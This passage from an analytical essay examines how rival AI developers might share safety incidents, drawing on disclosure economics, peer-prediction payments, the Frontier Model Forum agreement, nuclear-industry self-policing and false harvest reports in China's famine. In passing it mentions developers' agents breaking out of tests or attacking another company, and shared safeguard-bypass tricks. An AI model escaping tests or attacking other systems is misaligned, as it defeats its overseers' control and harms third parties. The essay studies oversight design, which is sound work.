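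*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate case for giving defenders a head start. It analyzes a contest between attackers, who need only one working exploit, and defenders, who must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides the same new AI model doesn't help the defenders and may hurt them, whereas early access gives defenders a useful lead. That supports Anthropic's decision to give defenders Mythos Preview first, but the analysis includes no rival developer that might accelerate, so it can't show whether Anthropic should have announced the model.

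### When news of a lead discourages a rival

Ding's results depend on several assumptions. Evidence of danger must be a good enough sign of progress. In the example, if fewer than 60 percent of developers with evidence were advanced, the rival would never accelerate after a warning. Advanced developers must also lose more than others when the rival speeds up, or they would have no extra reason to stay silent. The advanced share stays at exactly 60 percent only if there is a single rival with one fixed cost of accelerating. If the rival's costs vary, a larger subsidy raises the share slightly, but warnings and acceleration still increase together.

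The most important assumption is that the rival can still catch up. If the developer's lead were too great, news of progress would discourage the rival, because it would gain less by chasing a more advanced developer. Kocourek and Kováč, in a 2026 working paper that Ding cites, work out when revealing progress leads a rival to stop its research. An earlier version, Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2021), found that a firm gains by revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival hasn't already revealed one. In Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2008), a leader sometimes discloses results that its rival can learn from, because doing so shows that the leader is committed to the project and may lead the rival to drop out.

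A milestone can encourage a rival by showing that the problem can be solved, but it can also discourage the rival by showing that someone else is closer to solving it. Shao and colleagues (2026) find that firms disclose such milestones when the discouraging effect is stronger. A developer then has a commercial reason to publicise its progress, and a law requiring disclosure would add little. But Kim and Poggi find that firms are less willing to disclose interim breakthroughs when the rewards for winning are very large, as they may well be in AI.

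*Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) examined how drug companies responded when a competitor announced that it had started an early-phase trial in the same therapeutic area. Announcements by strong competitors discouraged investment, while those by weak competitors encouraged it. This seems to count against Ding's assumption, since the stronger competitor should be the one worth chasing. But patents can shut a late drug company out of a market, whereas an AI developer that arrives a few months late can still sell a similar model. If GPT-5.5 did match Mythos Preview by June, a rival was able to close Anthropic's lead.

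### Whether competitors should know where they stand

Economists and political scientists have also studied whether a dangerous race is safer when the competitors know each other's positions. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early model in which this information increases the risk, because teams that know they are close cut corners on safety to win. The model assumes that the best-performing team always wins.

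*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxed that assumption. In its model, two states differ in capability, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The winner then uses the technology, and the less performance it gave up, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that hits both states. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose performance is 0.5 ahead wins 62 percent of the time when m is 1 and 95 percent of the time when m is 6.

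When capabilities are public, two states may discover that they are far apart, so the leader can be careful and the laggard has little reason to gamble. If they discover that they are close, both may neglect safety. In a fully decisive race where the loser forfeits 90 percent of the prize, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe, while one that is only 0.09 ahead accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate, public information is more dangerous than private information when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, and safer when m is lower.

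They illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States was close behind, and it sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted of a huge arsenal of long-range missiles but gave no proof. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information would presumably have slowed the Americans down. These examples were selected to illustrate the effects, though, and the governments had many other reasons for what they did.

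Laggards may also be less willing to give up than the model implies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who fell behind developed less safely.

Whether competition between AI companies is decisive depends partly on what their leaders believe. So far, companies that fell behind have kept selling models and often caught up, which suggests that competition is not very decisive (a low m) and favours openness about capabilities. But if a company expects whoever automates AI research first to pull away from everyone else, it would see a small lead as decisive, and news that a rival was close would be dangerous. Biais, Landier and Vives also model an AI race in a 2026 working paper, which Ding groups with research on how much competitors' ability to observe each other affects risk-taking and restraint.

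News that a rival has stopped may have a very different effect from news that it is ahead. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in that position. Each firm's profits grow as its technology advances and shrink as its rival's does, and every advance at the frontier risks ending all profits permanently. A firm that stops can't restart.

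Suppose another month of research would raise a firm's profits by 5 percent and carry a 2 percent chance of disaster. The firm continues regardless of what its rival does. Later, the gain from another month falls below the risk, and each firm would rather stop as long as the other stops too. If each can see exactly what the other is doing, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and stop as well. If firms find out too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until the disaster happens.

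Faster detection doesn't always help, though. Each firm would like to stop second, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting for the other to stop first. In a version of the model where each firm also suspects that its rival may never stop, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can make an early stop impossible, although very fast detection makes it possible again. If trust is low enough, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium.

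A confidential channel for dangerous findings could do some harm if it also hid a developer's decision to stop. A developer that halts a training run because of what it found would want its rivals to know about the halt, and to believe it, without learning how advanced the model was. They might still guess, since the developer presumably found something serious enough to justify stopping.

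## Sharing reports among competitors when nobody can check them

A developer can tell its rivals that it has halted a training run, but they can't look inside the company to check. They can't check most of what it might tell them about incidents either. Economists have studied information sharing among competitors since the 1980s, usually for firms with private information about their costs or the demand for their products. At first, they studied when firms would want to share such information, and assumed that whatever firms shared was true.

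### When competitors gain by sharing

In *Duopoly information equilibrium* (Vives, 1984), two firms decide how much of their information about demand to put in a common pool, and then compete. If they sell similar products and choose how much to produce, neither shares anything, because news of strong demand would lead the rival to produce more and lower the price both receive. If they choose prices instead, both share everything, because a rival that expects strong demand will charge more, which lets the other firm charge more too. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) also finds that firms choosing output share nothing about demand, however closely their information is correlated.

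A firm may still agree to share if it would otherwise lose access to what the others know. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, show when such an exchange is profitable for firms that choose output and face the same uncertain demand. An extra unit of a rival's output must lower a firm's price by less than 2/(n + 1) times as much as an extra unit of its own, where n is the number of firms. The limit is two-thirds with two firms and two-sevenths with six, so the exchange is hardest to sustain among several firms with similar products, which describes the leading AI developers fairly well. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, found that sharing can also be profitable when costs rise steeply with output, and that consumers gain when firms share.

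A developer that helps a rival avoid an accident may spare itself the public reaction, but these models leave out this reason to share safety information. They also assume that a firm can't alter what it shares.

### Why a competitor would lie

In 1993 the economist Amir Ziv dropped that assumption. Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, restate his argument that every firm wants its rivals to think its costs are low, because they will then expect tough competition and produce less.

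Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, and its price is $120 minus $1 for every unit they sell between them. B's cost is $30 a unit, which both firms know. A's cost is either $15 or $45, and only A knows which. If A's cost is $45 and it says so, B makes 35 units, A makes 20, and A earns $400. If A instead claims a cost of $15 and B believes it, B makes only 25 units. A then makes 25 as well and earns $625. The table shows A's profit in each case.

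| | A claims a cost of $45 | A claims a cost of $15 |
|---|---|---|
| A's true cost is $45 | $400 | $625 |
| A's true cost is $15 | $1,225 | $1,600 |

A does better by claiming $15 whatever its true cost is. B knows this, so it ignores the claim and learns nothing.

A could make the claim believable by visibly wasting money. Suppose B believes that A's cost is $15 only if A first wastes $300. If A's cost is actually high, doing this would leave it with $325, less than the $400 it gets by telling the truth. If its cost is low, it would end up with $1,300, more than the $1,225 it gets when B thinks its cost is high. Any sum between $225 and $375 would likewise be worth wasting only if A's cost is low.

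However, A may burn more money than it gains from being believed. If A's two possible costs are equally likely and it burns the minimum of $225 whenever its cost is low, it earns $887.50 on average, compared with $956.25 if it never communicated. If B also had a secret cost, the two firms could pay each other instead of burning money, and the payments would largely cancel out.

AI developers could lie to each other for similar reasons. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down might tell them that a promising line of research had turned out to be dangerous. The warning would be more believable if the developer also delayed a profitable product, since a bluffing developer would be less willing to give up the revenue.

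Competitors could also agree to punish each other for lying, but Goltsman and Pavlov cite Ziv's point that such a contract may violate antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. This could be a problem for the refundable deposits that Kolt and colleagues suggest for a voluntary group of developers.

### What an intermediary can do

Goltsman and Pavlov find that a neutral intermediary can sometimes make firms tell the truth without payments. In their example, each of two firms has either high or low costs, and a low-cost firm always produces as much as it can. Both firms report privately to the intermediary, which makes an announcement only if both report high costs.

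A high-cost firm that lies still gets its rival to produce less. But because the intermediary then says nothing, the firm doesn't learn what its rival will do and has to guess how much to produce. With one set of numbers that fits the example, guessing costs a firm more than it gains by lying if each firm is at least 63 percent likely to have low costs.

An intermediary for AI developers could use the same idea by telling a developer how others had dealt with a weakness only if the developer admitted that its own model had it. A developer that falsely denied the weakness would look safer but would have to find the fix alone. This works only if the fix is hard to find and the developer can't get it from someone else.

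Intermediaries can also hide what each firm reported by publishing only totals. Competition authorities tend to prefer totals because cartel members can't use them to identify a firm that breaks their agreement. The Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar refiners from 1928 to 1936, gathered and combined its members' data under confidentiality rules. Goltsman and Pavlov note a suggestion that it did this to get honest figures.

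### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports when nobody can observe the truth. It pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for tasks such as reviewing products and research proposals.

Suppose a researcher publishes a trick for getting past the safeguards of AI models. Developers A and B each test their own model in private. From experience, everyone knows that of every 100 such tricks, 8 work on both developers' models, 12 work only on A's, 12 work only on B's and 68 work on neither. The scheme then runs as follows:

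1. A and B each tell a central body whether their model is affected, without seeing the other's answer.
2. The centre turns A's answer into a forecast of B's. If A answers "affected", the forecast gives B a 40 percent chance of answering the same, since 8 of the 20 tricks that work on A's model also work on B's. If A answers "not affected", the forecast gives B a 15 percent chance of being affected (12 out of 80).
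3. The centre compares the forecast with B's actual answer and gives A a score. The score is twice the probability that the forecast gave to B's actual answer, minus the sum of the squares of the forecast's two probabilities.
4. The centre pays A $1 million per point, and pays B in the same way for predicting A's answer.

The table shows the points that A can earn.

| | B answers "affected" | B answers "not affected" |
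|---|---|---|
| A answers "affected" | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| A answers "not affected" | −0.445 | 0.955 |

Suppose A's model is affected and B answers honestly. B has a 40 percent chance of answering "affected". If A is honest, it expects 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.52 points, or $520,000. If A lies, it expects 0.4 × (−0.445) + 0.6 × 0.955 = 0.395 points, or $395,000. If A's model isn't affected, A earns $745,000 on average by being honest and $620,000 by lying. So A does best by telling the truth as long as B does, and the same is true of B. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

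This works because the scoring rule is "proper", meaning a forecaster earns the most on average by giving its true belief. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the forecaster loses an average of 2(p − q)² points compared with an accurate forecast. Here a lie moves the forecast by 25 percentage points, from 40 to 15 percent or from 15 to 40, so the average loss is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 points, or $125,000. A doesn't need to do this arithmetic, but it has to trust the centre to do it correctly.

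Paying developers simply for matching answers wouldn't work. If A's model is affected, B's still has a 60 percent chance of being unaffected, so A would be more likely to match B by denying the weakness.

### False answers that pay as well as the truth

Truthful reporting is only one of the equilibria. If B always answers "not affected", A earns 0.955 points by doing the same and only 0.68 by admitting a weakness. So if both developers deny every weakness, neither has a reason to stop. Each then earns $955,000 per question, compared with an average of $700,000 when both are honest. They could also both answer "affected" every time, though this would earn them only $280,000. Joint denial is more worrying because it pays best and developers would also want it for commercial reasons.

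*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which workers recruited online answered yes-or-no questions over many rounds. The payments were meant to reward honesty, but the workers soon settled on false reports that paid more than the truth. A control group that received a flat fee told the truth more often.

Later designs pay less for false agreement. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes payments that make truth-telling earn more than any other equilibrium, although the centre has to know in advance how the parties' information is related. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that a centre without this knowledge can't always make truth-telling earn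 strictly more than an arrangement in which everyone swaps the labels, saying "yes" for "no" and "no" for "yes". They consider such swaps unnatural and risky, because everyone has to coordinate. Developers would also gain little by swapping, since each would be claiming weaknesses it didn't have.

Asking several similar questions helps deter blanket denial. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) uses a formula that awards two parties points for agreeing on the same question and deducts points for agreeing across different questions. With the figures above, honest developers give the same answer about the same trick 76 percent of the time. If the centre compares A's answer about one trick with B's answer about another, they match 68 percent of the time, so each developer earns the difference, 0.08 points on average. Developers that always answer "not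 affected" match 100 percent of the time either way and earn nothing. The paper also uses cryptography to calculate the payments without showing either party's answers to a central body, which might suit rivals that don't trust one.

Real evidence is also rarely a plain yes or no. A trick might work once in three attempts or once in fifty, so the centre has to set a threshold for "affected". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies what happens to this threshold when the centre pays for simple agreement. In its example, the average reading is 0 and the centre asks for "high" above 0.1. Someone with a reading of 0.11 should answer "high", but answers "low" because they think another person has only a 48 percent chance of being above the threshold. As more people near the threshold do this, the threshold people actually use rises to perhaps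 0.13, then 0.16, until everyone answers "low" whatever they have seen. Payment formulas that use several questions can prevent this drift, but they often give the centre little control over where the threshold settles.

### Would peer prediction work for AI developers?

Peer prediction works only when one developer's experience helps predict another's. Most incidents that stay inside a company don't meet this condition. Suppose developer B has a 10 percent chance of reporting an incident in a given month, whether or not developer A has had one. Both of A's possible answers then produce the same forecast of B's report and the same payment, so A gains nothing by being honest. The method could work for questions about known tricks, common software or attackers who target several companies, but it can't reveal that one developer's agents broke out of a test.

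There are also very few developers. Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until everyone has answered, then choosing at random whose report each person has to predict, to make coordination harder. Half a dozen companies whose safety staff already meet could defeat this precaution with a simple understanding that everyone denies everything. The centre also needs at least three participants to make the payments add up to zero.

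Developers also have a commercial incentive to lie. Miller and colleagues show that the centre can offset a conflict of interest by scaling up every payment. In the running example, hiding an incident saves a developer $16 million on average when there is no penalty. If denying a weakness saved as much, each point would have to be worth $128 million, because honesty earns an affected developer only 0.125 points more than a lie. Payments would then range from a charge of $57 million to a reward of $122 million, and an honest developer with an unaffected model would have a 15 percent chance of having to pay the charge. Larger payments would also make it more profitable for developers to deny a weakness together.

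The formula with several questions is cheaper. It would need about $40 million per point for each question, because an affected developer that lies loses 0.4 points on average. But if a lie protected a lead over a rival worth $1 billion, the figure would rise to $2.5 billion per point, and it is hard to see who would pay that much.

Even where peer prediction is suitable, someone can often check the answer directly. B can test in a few minutes whether a trick works on a model that A sells to the public. Miller and colleagues note that a centre with evidence of its own could pay people for predicting that evidence. An outside evaluator could therefore test a random sample of models and compare the results with the developers' answers. Peer prediction would add more for unreleased models, which rivals can't test, though developers also have the most to protect with those models.

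### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main arrangement for sharing safety information between AI developers uses none of these payments. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and Nvidia, which later signed the White House accord, are not among them. The agreement covers three categories of information:

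- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in models, such as tricks for getting past safeguards or ways of corrupting training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who is behind the attempts and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

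None of these categories is specifically for incidents. A developer whose agents had attacked another company could report the attack as evidence of a dangerous capability, but the published categories don't make clear that it should.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members may use the information they receive only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. These include improving safeguards, testing models, preparing for incidents and creating training data to fix known safety gaps. The rule is meant to keep competitors from using a warning about a capability as a research tip. It is hard to enforce because other members can't see what a company does with a warning, and the company's researchers can't forget that the capability exists.

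The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It says the system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. Limiting the agreement to a few kinds of safety information helps with both, since members have no obvious reason to discuss prices, customers or release dates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of a race between AI companies, also distinguishes safety standards from agreements on prices or output, but it doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

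In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of tricks for defeating safeguards. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

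These statements are good evidence that competitors can run such a channel, which was far from certain beforehand. They don't include the number of reports, a breakdown by member, or an example of a company disclosing something that embarrassed it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also found very few public details of how the sharing works. Members may well be sharing a lot about outsiders who attack their models, since a developer can report an attacker without admitting much about itself.

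The events of July 2026 are a small test of the agreement. Anthropic searched its old test runs only after OpenAI's public admission about Hugging Face. Neither company has said that OpenAI warned other members through the Forum before then.

### Taking without giving

A member of the Forum could read what the others send and contribute little itself. The Forum's public documents don't mention a minimum contribution, a penalty or a way to exclude a member that withholds information, though the agreement itself may contain such terms.

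Suppose each of the six members learns one lesson a year. The lesson is worth $1 million to each of the other five, but sharing it costs the member $3 million by making its rivals more competitive. If everyone shares, each member gains $5 million and loses $3 million, for a net gain of $2 million. A member that keeps its lesson to itself while the others share gains the full $5 million. If all six reason this way, none of them shares or gains anything.

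Excluding members that hold back would solve this if the others could tell who was doing it. If the group catches a member with probability *d* and the member then receives nothing, holding back is worth $5 million × (1 − *d*), which is less than the $2 million from sharing only if *d* is above 60 percent. The group might catch members that often when they hide a weakness that everyone's models share, but it almost certainly couldn't when they hide a lesson from an incident on their own servers.

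A rule that counted contributions would be easier to run, but a member could satisfy it by sending many minor tricks and keeping back the one that mattered. The group could ask recipients to rate how useful each report was, although rivals might mark each other down or trade good ratings. Members could also take turns, starting with less sensitive lessons, so that nobody gave away much before seeing whether the others shared too.

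*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a dedicated professional body for sharing information about AI, like the centres through which companies in other industries warn each other about cyberattacks. It lists membership fees, tiers of access and incentives to take part among the matters still to settle. The body's own staff could investigate and combine reports, which would make membership more valuable. A member could still withhold information, but it would have more to lose if the others found out and excluded it.

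### How nuclear plants police each other

The American nuclear industry went further after the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve there stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. That incident caused no serious damage, and the lesson from it never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

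In 1979 the US nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It circulates lessons from events at individual plants, and it inspects the plants itself rather than relying on their own accounts. Teams that include engineers from other utilities visit each plant roughly every two years, watch the staff at work and inspect the records. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5.

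INPO doesn't publish the ratings, so a frank assessment doesn't immediately become a newspaper story or a lawsuit. But the utilities' chief executives learn them at an annual meeting, where those with poor ratings have to face the others. The ratings also affect what utilities pay for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own together. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO, so a utility can't easily escape a bad rating by leaving.

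The executives care about each other's plants because an accident at one could turn the public and the government against all of them. AI developers have a similar interest, since the White House responded to Anthropic's visa incident by demanding reports from developers in general.

Developers that share an interest can still be tempted to leave the expense to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the industry, but that each still has a strong incentive to cut corners because its competitors would bear most of the losses. Suppose a disaster would cost six developers $1 billion each. A precaution that lowers its probability by one percentage point is worth $60 million to the industry but only $10 million to the developer that pays for it. If it costs $20 million, no developer will take it alone.

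The comparison with nuclear power is also weaker because utilities competed less than AI developers do. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so one could help another run its reactor better without losing customers. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and an inspector from a rival company would learn valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably have to use its own permanent staff or independent evaluators. Ratings would also be harder to produce, because inspectors have much less experience judging how well an AI company is run than the decades they have with reactors.

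Private pressure had limits even in the nuclear industry. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to correct the problems. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board directly, and the company's senior executives left. The threat that a regulator would close a plant probably made INPO's criticism more effective at other plants too.

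*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* judged in 2025 that the Frontier Model Forum had "a very long way to go" to become an equivalent of INPO. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that these three Forum members hope to launch a separate safety standards organisation by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. That authority can fine or expel its members, and federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. Unless a law or an insurer requires AI developers to belong to the new body, a developer expelled for hiding incidents could carry on training and selling models.

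## Crop statistics: false reports from officials and farmers

INPO sends inspectors to nuclear plants because a utility that assessed itself would have an interest in the result. Governments have long had the same problem with harvests, since often only the farmers and the local officials who oversaw them knew how much grain there was. Farmers gain by understating the harvest if they expect the state to take part of it, while officials gain by overstating it if they expect a large harvest to get them promoted.

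In China in the late 1950s, officials and farmers both had strong reasons to misreport. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed more people than any other in history. Estimates range from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*). Economists still disagree about how much of the famine was due to false reports.

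### Hidden grain and invented grain

From 1953, the state was the only legal buyer of grain in China. Farmers kept some for food, seed and animals and had to sell the rest at a price the government set. The government used this grain to feed the cities, exported some to pay for machinery, and sold some back to villages that ran short. A farmer who looked poor could hope to sell less grain to the state and buy more back.

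*Farmers Do Not Live in Glass Houses* (Mahler, 2026) describes officials near Shanghai in 1955 who could not tell which families needed grain and which were faking hunger. They complained that farmers' houses were not made of glass. The authorities tried letting villagers vote on how much grain to keep, and later ran campaigns against concealment. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010), an earlier draft of the study by Meng and colleagues, cites accounts of searchers digging up fields and the floors of homes.

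Local officials were under the opposite pressure. In 1957, the Communist Party leader Mao Zedong began the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which punished nearly half a million people, many of them for criticising party policy. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) notes that objecting to the grain policy was one of the main grounds for accusing someone. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise very quickly, which depended on taking more grain from fewer farm workers.

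Officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, trace the competition from a commune in Henan province, which claimed in June 1958 to have grown about 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare. By late September, officials in Qinghai were claiming 64 tonnes. The highest claim for rice was about 450 tonnes per hectare, or 45 kilograms from every square metre.

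### How a false harvest became a real quota

Until 1957, the government estimated what each piece of land normally yielded and fixed its deliveries for three years. In 1958 it began to set them according to the harvest it expected in the coming year. An exaggerated report could now raise the amount that a village had to hand over:

1. Village leaders reported their harvest, and officials at each higher level combined the figures and passed them on.
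2. Beijing used the provincial totals to decide how much grain each province owed.
3. Provinces and counties divided these demands among the villages.
4. Collectors took the grain from whatever the village had actually grown.

Small exaggerations at each level of government could compound into a large error. If the village, commune, county, prefecture and province each added 15 percent before passing the figure up, the total that reached Beijing would be about twice the real harvest.

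He and Wu cite evidence that the state claimed 80 to 90 percent of any surplus. Suppose a village grows 1,000 tonnes and needs 700 for food and seed. At 85 percent, the state takes 255 tonnes and leaves 745. If the village's leaders exaggerate the harvest by only 30 percent, to 1,300 tonnes, the surplus on paper doubles to 600 tonnes. The state then takes 510 tonnes and leaves 490.

The real exaggerations were much larger. Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported for 1958 with later estimates of what they grew. The table shows five provinces and the total for all 22.

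| Province | Reported harvest, million tonnes | Actual harvest, million tonnes | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |
| All 22 provinces | 417 | 186 | 125% |

China's leaders knew that officials exaggerated, but not by how much. In November 1958, the vice premier in charge of agriculture adjusted for inflated reports and still estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst, when it was about 200 million.

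Even if Beijing had correctly guessed the average exaggeration, applying the same discount everywhere would not have solved the problem, because a uniform discount penalises the places that exaggerate least. If Beijing had cut every province's figure by 55 percent, the total for the 22 provinces would have been about right. But Shandong would still have appeared to have 84 percent more grain than it did, and Jilin only half of what it had.

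Beijing acted on these figures. Worried about what to do with so much grain, Mao proposed planting less, and the area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Net grain exports rose to 4.2 million tonnes in 1959, the highest of the decade. According to He and Wu, the state took 40 percent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, while output fell by 13 percent over the same period.

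Collectors who found too little grain often concluded that farmers were hiding it. They searched homes, detained heads of households and withheld rations. Farmers had been concealing grain for years, so an honest claim that the store was empty sounded like a dishonest one. The farmers' understatements gave officials an excuse to disbelieve the evidence that would have exposed the officials' overstatements, so the two errors didn't cancel out.

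### Whether Beijing knew about the famine

If local officials concealed the famine successfully, they must have known more about it than the central government did. Fan and colleagues infer what each group knew in 1959 from how it distributed grain. The central government decided how much grain left each province, and from 1958 provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own villages. A government that knew where people were starving should have taken less grain from those places or sent more to them.

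Fan and colleagues tested this with provincial records from 1954 to 1966. The table gives their estimates for each 100 tonnes that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–1957 average.

| Year | Change in grain leaving the province | Change in grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 tonnes | +22 tonnes |
| 1956 | −29 tonnes | +26 tonnes |
| 1959 | +4 tonnes, indistinguishable from zero | +15 tonnes |
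| 1960 | −4 tonnes, indistinguishable from zero | +11 tonnes |
| 1961 | −12 tonnes | +5 tonnes |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined harvests, Beijing took less grain from the provinces that had lost most. In 1959 and 1960 it did not, although provincial officials were already selling more grain back to the worst-hit areas. Fan and colleagues found broadly the same contrast when they measured the famine by deaths or by births.

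The provinces provided only limited relief, partly because they had to hide it. An official who had reported a record harvest could hardly ask for emergency grain, and risked punishment if Beijing noticed that the granaries held less than the records showed.

This evidence shows convincingly that provincial officials responded before Beijing did, but it is less convincing about why Beijing didn't respond. Fan and colleagues assume that the leaders would have helped if they had known, because peasants were the party's main supporters and Beijing reversed its policies in 1961. But Beijing was partly responsible for its own ignorance. When a few local officials reported shortages in 1959, Beijing told them to find their own solutions. Months later they reported that the problem was under control, although it had become worse. In the summer of 1959, Mao also purged the defence minister, Peng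 Dehuai, who had criticised the false harvest reports.

Other sources of information had disappeared too. The government had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and newspapers were celebrating record yields. The national statistics bureau depended on local offices that answered to local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders and keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them.

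### Ambition and fear

Some provinces took far more of their farmers' grain than others. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) attributes much of this difference to provincial leaders' career prospects. Alternate members of the party's Central Committee gained a great deal in status and privilege if they were promoted to full member. Full members had less to hope for, because the only higher body was the Politburo. It had only about 20 members, most of them veterans of the party's early wars, according to a summary of the argument in *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011).

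Kung and Chen find that provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3 percent higher than provinces under full members, which corresponded to about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. They estimate that political rank explains about 17 percent of the excess death rate. A later study, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), compared alternates with the full members who ranked just above them and found a procurement difference three times the average. This supports the career explanation, because the leaders closest to promotion seem to have responded most.

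But Kung and Chen measured how much grain leaders took, not how much they lied about the harvest. An ambitious leader could have collected too much without inflating any figures.

He and Wu have more direct evidence on lying, and they emphasise fear over ambition. They counted the victims of the Anti-Rightist Campaign in about 1,400 counties and searched the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, for reports of record harvests in each county. Counties that had punished more people were more likely to announce a record during the Great Leap. The effect was small, about two percentage points for an increase from 55 victims to 226, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak.

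The same increase in victims made it 11 percentage points more likely that the state left a county with less grain than a minimum ration. It was also associated with a rise in deaths from 26 to 28 per thousand people in a famine year. He and Wu find the same pattern in counties whose party secretary changed between 1957 and 1959, which suggests that it isn't just due to zealous leaders who were in office in both years. They find no such relationship for two earlier campaigns of repression that had nothing to do with grain.

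Officials had reason to think that an honest figure would end their careers, or worse, and would look like sabotage next to a neighbour's higher one. Neither study implies that they wanted people to starve.

### A famine without false reports

Meng and colleagues think that much of the famine could have happened even if nobody had lied. They estimate that rural people had an average of 2,329 calories a day left after procurement in 1959, almost three times the 804 they consider necessary to prevent high mortality. The 804 figure is an average across all ages and looks very low for people doing farm work, but 2,329 also exceeds the 1,871 calories they allow for heavy labour and healthy children. There was enough food on average, so some places must have had much less than others.

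Death rates in China were also higher where farmers grew more grain per person, whereas in most famines the regions that grow the least food suffer most. Meng and colleagues blame a procurement system that was inflexible, because officials set each region's deliveries before they knew the harvest, and progressive, because they took a larger share from productive regions.

The 2010 draft illustrates this with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tonnes of food. There is an 80 percent chance of a normal harvest and a 20 percent chance of a poor one. The government works out the average harvest in advance and sets deliveries that would give each place 120 tonnes on average. It can't change these deliveries afterwards.

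| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 225 | 150 | 0 |
| Poor harvest | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Average harvest | 216 | 144 | 0 |
| Grain taken or given every year | −96 | −24 | +120 |
| Left to eat after a normal harvest | 129 | 126 | 120 |
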